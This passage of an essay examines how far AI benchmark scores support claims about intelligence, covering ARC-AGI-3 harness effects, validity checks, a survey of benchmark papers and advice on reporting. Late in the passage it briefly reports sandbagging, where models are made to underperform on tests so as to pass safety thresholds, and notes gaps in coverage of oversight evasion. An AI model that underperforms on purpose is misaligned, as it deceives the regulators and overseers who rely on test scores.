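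Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A model that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 67%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people gets 25%. The score combines efficiency with success, so a reader can't tell from the total which of the two a model lacked.

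Actions are a reasonable measure of experience within a game, although they don't include thinking time, computation or anything the model learned before the game began. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 only tries to limit prior knowledge, by using new games and keeping most of them secret. A model that had trained on a million home-made games could get the same score as one that had never seen a game, though the second would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

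The score may also reflect skills that ARC Prize didn't intend to test. ARC Prize says that perception doesn't limit leading models, citing a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a public game without changing how the game presented its grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The two claims may be compatible, because the harness let the model run code on its past observations, which could also help it pick out objects in a grid of numbers.

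### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a provider adapter. These are three of the six reasoning settings it tried:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
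|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand that recorded details such as the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Astra's 62.7% score measures how well it learns a new game when it must also select what to record.

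The adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of discarding it. OpenAI designed these features for general use, and any developer can switch them on. The 99.9% therefore measures how well Astra plays with the memory system its makers intended it to have.

OpenAI had already found that memory mattered a great deal. In July, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

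Many people, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% on the private games with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. The article also pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

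*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The choice of setup can affect the ranking, and which score better measures intelligence depends on the comparison. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their own thoughts between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

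ARC Prize also found that, in the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the average tester. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as many actions as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models learned to finish the games. Similarly, in one run the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* finished 143 of 183 public levels, typically with 23% fewer actions than the human baseline, but scored only 59.4%. Such systems seem to lose most of their points on levels they don't finish.

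ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. *ARC-AGI-3* treats actions as a stand-in for all the resources a player uses, including computation, but Astra was more efficient than the testers in actions and less efficient in money.

Harnesses built for the benchmark can raise scores further without any change to the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 95.35% with theirs. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) attributes a contest system's success to many design and training choices rather than any single component. By Chollet's definition,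 some of the intelligence behind such scores belongs to the engineers who built the systems.

### A moving definition or moving tests

ARC Prize said that Astra had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but it repeated its warning from the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove AGI. It explained that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

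ARC Prize calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". A sceptic could take this as another example of benchmark developers redefining intelligence whenever models pass their tests. It could also mean that ARC Prize kept the same definition and replaced tests that no longer measured it.

The wording of the definition has changed little. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, with human tasks as the reference, and in 2026 ARC Prize defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This consistency is only weak evidence that the benchmarks were built from the definition, because almost any new test would fit such a broad definition.

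The timing of the new versions and the reasons for them are more informative. ARC-AGI-2 appeared a few months after reasoning models did well on its predecessor, which fits either reading. But ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from solved. Chollet had also said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". So he had announced in advance that he would keep replacing the tests, and when he would stop. There was also evidence that models had practised on ARC puzzles, which under his definition is a direct reason to replace them, since a score that depends on heavy practice shows skill rather than efficient learning.

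ARC Prize also accepted the result when its prediction about efficiency failed, and said that Astra had surpassed human parity by the benchmark's own measure. Its biggest rule change favoured the models. In March it planned to report official scores without a special harness, but in September it decided to publish adapter scores as well, which raised Astra's best result by 37 points.

On balance, the evidence up to ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the definition stayed the same, though the emphasis has shifted. In his original formula, Chollet assumed that a task would give the system feedback on its answers. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to discover the goal for themselves. This still fits the definition, because ordinary people can do it.

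Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. If ordinary testers can solve those tasks without training and leading models can't, ARC Prize will have found another skill that people acquire more efficiently than AI does. If most testers fail too, ARC Prize will be holding AI to a higher standard than the one in its definition.

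## Checking what benchmark scores support, and how to report them

Chollet defined intelligence before he built a test for it, but scientists have often started measuring something before they could define it. People used thermometers long before anyone had a good theory of temperature, and if they had waited for the theory, they might never have found it. This is the best defence of AI developers who choose benchmarks before defining intelligence. Perhaps benchmarks are like early thermometers, and a proper concept of machine intelligence will come later.

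### How thermometers improved without a theory

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Early instrument makers couldn't see temperature, so they inferred it from something they could see, such as the height of a column of liquid. They needed to know how the liquid expands as it warms, but they needed a thermometer to find that out.

They couldn't ignore the problem, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, compares three that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but not in between:

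| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. In the 1770s, the best thermometers marked it at points several degrees Fahrenheit apart. The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that steam at standard pressure turned out to be a more reliable reference than the water.

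In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed, because a type that gives two readings in the same conditions can't be a good standard. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0°C and another, made with different glass, read 360.5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of one another even when he changed the density of the air. This was a good reason to stop using mercury at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right.

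Other scientists compared instruments that worked in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical thermocouple, and all of them gave about −40°C. Three instruments this different are unlikely to share the same error. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and his work with James Joule connected that definition to real gas thermometers. People had used flawed instruments to help find the flaws, which Chang compares to looking through his own scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them. His example appears in NYU's notes.

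Intelligence testing also began with rough instruments, but Akbay argues in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that the way psychologists checked them then became circular. They compared new tests with teachers' opinions and the scores from other tests, and had no theory they could use to identify when a test was wrong. The most popular IQ tests have hardly changed in content or format for a century. "Circular" may be too harsh, since IQ scores also help predict things outside the tests, such as job performance. But Akbay has a point that successful prediction became the main defence of the tests and removed some of the pressure on psychologists to explain what they were measuring.

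Agreement between two AI benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement between two thermometers, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks. AI researchers also lack a theory comparable to Kelvin's theory of temperature. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlines what one might look like, but it only hypothesizes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes.

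A single agreed scale for intelligence may not be possible. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference abstract about Chang's ideas, argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Intelligence may be more like quality of life, since people disagree about which abilities matter most. Researchers can still check whether their instruments agree, as Regnault did.

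### Four checks on a benchmark

A test has content validity if it covers the whole of an ability rather than just the part that is easy to test. The AIME mathematics competition, which OpenAI used in its GPT-5 launch, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark made only of such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

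Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, as Regnault's air thermometers did. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. If it does, it should rank models in roughly the same order as other tests of mathematical reasoning.

A test also needs discriminant validity: its results should differ from those of tests for something else. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. If BBQ ranks models in much the same order as reasoning tests do, its scores are poor evidence about bias.

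Predictive validity is the most practical of the four, because it concerns how well a score predicts what a model will do outside the test. In τ-Bench, AI agents serve customers simulated by language models. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a study that replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations had underestimated the agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. Switching from one simulator to another also changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly and therefore lack construct validity.

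### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often benchmark makers provide this kind of evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

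| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores | 16.0% |

Among the papers with a definition, 47.8% defined something contested, such as harmlessness. About 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Even a contested definition is much better than none, because readers can see what the score refers to.

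The 53.4% is fairly generous, because the reviewers counted arguments as well as data. Authors could get credit, for instance, for suggesting that their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers separately assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the papers reviewed were conference papers, which had to satisfy expert referees. Launch posts probably do worse, because they have no referees.

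### Whether the labels on benchmarks hold up

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out the convergent and discriminant checks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, after testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety topics such as bias and the refusal of dangerous requests. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers intended to measure and compared how each one ranked the models. The main analysis covers 48 benchmarks, because they left out four for saturation and four whose required answer format seemed to affect the rankings.

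Scores on ability benchmarks with the same label mostly correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks often didn't. Many of the correlations between bias tests, for example, were close to zero or negative, so a model might do well on one and badly on another. Bias can take many forms, so this doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, but a developer who calls a model "less biased" needs to specify the test.

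The ability benchmarks had a different problem. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues checked this using answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the results for each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, either from one ability score per model or from a separate score for each benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, separate scores should have helped most for mixed pairs:

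| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

These predictions are scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Separate scores helped slightly less for a mixed pair than for two reasoning tests. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests.

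A strong general factor would produce this pattern among the ability tests, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove its effect before comparing the tests. It may be hiding a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge. For now, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is decent evidence that a model is more capable than most, but weak evidence that it is especially good at reasoning.

In a statistical model of how well pairs of benchmarks agreed, having the same scoring format counted for about twice as much as having the same label. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge were especially likely to agree. Pouillet's result was convincing because his instruments worked differently, but two benchmarks with similar AI judges may agree only because the judges make the same mistakes.

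BBQ, which is often the only bias test in a commercial launch, failed the discriminant check because its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which is reassuring. But all the benchmarks consisted of single exchanges that a computer could score, so the study can't show whether the long agent tasks in recent launches have the same problems.

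### ARC-AGI and practical tasks

Dhar and colleagues, who argue against basing evaluation on intelligence, examined predictive validity. They charted models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their ratings on Arena, then called LMArena. A second chart covered three practical benchmarks, for question answering, extracting names and other details from text, and programming. The patterns differed, and the researchers concluded that intelligence benchmarks "fail to predict what we actually care about".

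That conclusion is too strong for two charts with no correlation coefficient. Dhar and colleagues note that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score doesn't necessarily do better on Arena, but this is true of any two tests that don't rank models identically. Correlations also shrink when the models are similar. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across a wide range of models, they correlate at about 0.4 within a group whose scores on one of the tests are a third as spread out. A vote on Arena also shows which answer a visitor preferred, which isn't always the one most useful at work.

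Even a very low correlation wouldn't show that ARC-AGI fails to measure efficiency in learning, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. A model can be excellent at office work because its developer trained it heavily on such work. A low correlation would still matter to a company about to choose a model based on its ARC-AGI score. Dhar and colleagues are right that such a company needs evidence, but their comparison is too rough to settle the matter.

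### When prediction is enough

A buyer may not need a definition of intelligence if a benchmark score predicts how well a model does useful work. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) applies this reasoning to AGI. It argues that most people care about AGI because it could replace workers in specific jobs, so researchers should test models on those jobs and make "weaker statements" about what models can do in general.

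Many decisions about models don't require a definition of intelligence. A company that wants a model to answer customers' emails can try several models on a few hundred old emails, have its staff grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and pick the model with the best grades. It doesn't even need to define customer service. A developer can use much the same method to check whether a change in training made a model better at fixing bugs.

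But this works only if the future tasks resemble the ones in the test. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that they often don't for general-purpose models, because people keep finding uses that nobody anticipated during testing. Suppose the company decides that its winner is the most intelligent model and gives it contracts to review. The model's performance on emails is poor evidence for that decision unless the company knows what answering emails and reviewing contracts have in common. A definition of the ability would help, as long as someone had tested whether the ability carries over. Similarly, a bank that chose a model for its BBQ accuracy might get one that reasons well but still discriminates against some customers.

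The objection fails more seriously when a score serves as a safety threshold. Regulators can't wait for enough disasters to check which scores predicted them, so they have to rely more on content validity. That requires them to state the danger they are worried about and make sure the test covers it.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to be very important in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. But Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. More than 60% of the coverage relevant to the Act concerned models' tendency to make things up.

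A threshold can also give developers a reason to want a low score. Eriksson and colleagues mention research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. The proposed limits on perplexity have the same weakness.

Caban suggests requiring stronger evidence when more depends on the score. He proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect: 0.67 for exploratory research, 0.70 for safety and bias scores, and 0.80 for scores that determine whether a system can be deployed. The exact numbers are debatable, but it makes sense to demand more from a test that could let a dangerous model through than from one that ranks chatbots.

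### Rewriting a launch sentence

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its table of results included a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of office workflows. With that score as the example, the part about intelligence becomes three separate claims:

| | Rewritten claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score | In September 2026, Astra completed 41.4% of the AutomationBench workflows, give or take about 4 points, at its best reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18.1%. We have no score for office workers. | The tasks, or a report from an auditor who has seen them; details of the harness, including tools, time limits and number of attempts; the results of every run |
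| Ability | Astra is better than Sol at office work that involves several apps. | Similar results on another office benchmark with a different kind of grader; signs that the lead isn't just due to general ability; a trial in real offices |
| Intelligence | By the definition below, Astra is more intelligent than any other public model. | A definition chosen before the results were known; tests that cover it; rival models tested under the same conditions; a lead that doesn't depend on one choice of weights |

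The margin of 4 points assumes that OpenAI used about 657 workflows, as Artificial Analysis does in its version of the test. The usual formula for a 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.414 × 0.586 / 657) ≈ 0.038

Astra's lead over Sol is 23 points, far more than chance would explain. The ability claim is also plausible, but it needs evidence from outside this benchmark. The intelligence claim is much harder to defend. Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on two of the sixteen tests that OpenAI reported for both, so OpenAI would need a definition that explains why those two matter less than the others. "Aligned" would need its own table, and the disagreement among safety benchmarks suggests it would be at least as hard to fill in.

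A score claim should state the harness and the reasoning setting. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. A developer who tries six reasoning settings and publishes only the best score will benefit a little from luck, so it is better to choose the setting in advance or publish all six scores.

A report of a human baseline should state who the people were, how many took part and what tools they had. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that even PISA, the large international test of schoolchildren, underrepresents the world's variation in education, which can distort claims that a model is at "human level". Reporting what a useless agent would score also helps. In one benchmark that Caban mentions, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, so a score of 45% would be much less impressive than it looked.

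A missing benchmark is the hardest thing for a reader to notice. If two equally good models each win ten of 20 tests by luck, either developer could publish only the ten its model won and show it ahead on every one. *K-Bench* (2026) cites research showing that leaderboards can reward such selective reporting. A launch post should therefore list every benchmark the developer ran, with a reason for each omission. Readers of the Astra launch post would then have known whether OpenAI had run GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work.

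Developers should also disclose which model took each test and who funded the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives an example of each problem. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team behind Llama 4 had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, but neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI had announced its o3 model and the model's record score on the benchmark.

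Bean and colleagues published a checklist that has benchmark makers define what they are measuring, state what they left out and check whether the required answer format affects the scores. EvalCards, a template for reporting how someone ran an evaluation, has no field for agreement between graders, and Caban recommends adding one. Of the 55 papers on AI agents in his survey, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

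The most useful addition would be results for individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers and researchers to publish each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

Results for each question can change how a reader interprets a small lead. Suppose one model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly and another answers 320. If the second model got everything the first did plus 20 more, it is almost certainly better at this kind of question. But it might have answered 110 questions that the first model missed and missed 90 that the first model answered. Two equally good models that differed on 200 questions would have a gap of at least 20 questions about 18% of the time.

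Dhar and colleagues give another reason to look beyond the average score. Two models can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some very easy ones. A company would probably find the first model much easier to work with, since its staff could learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

The main objection to publishing every question is that developers may then train on them, so ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis keep many of theirs private. A partial solution is to publish the result for each question under a number, but not the question. Outsiders could then calculate margins of error and compare models question by question, and an independent auditor could check the questions.
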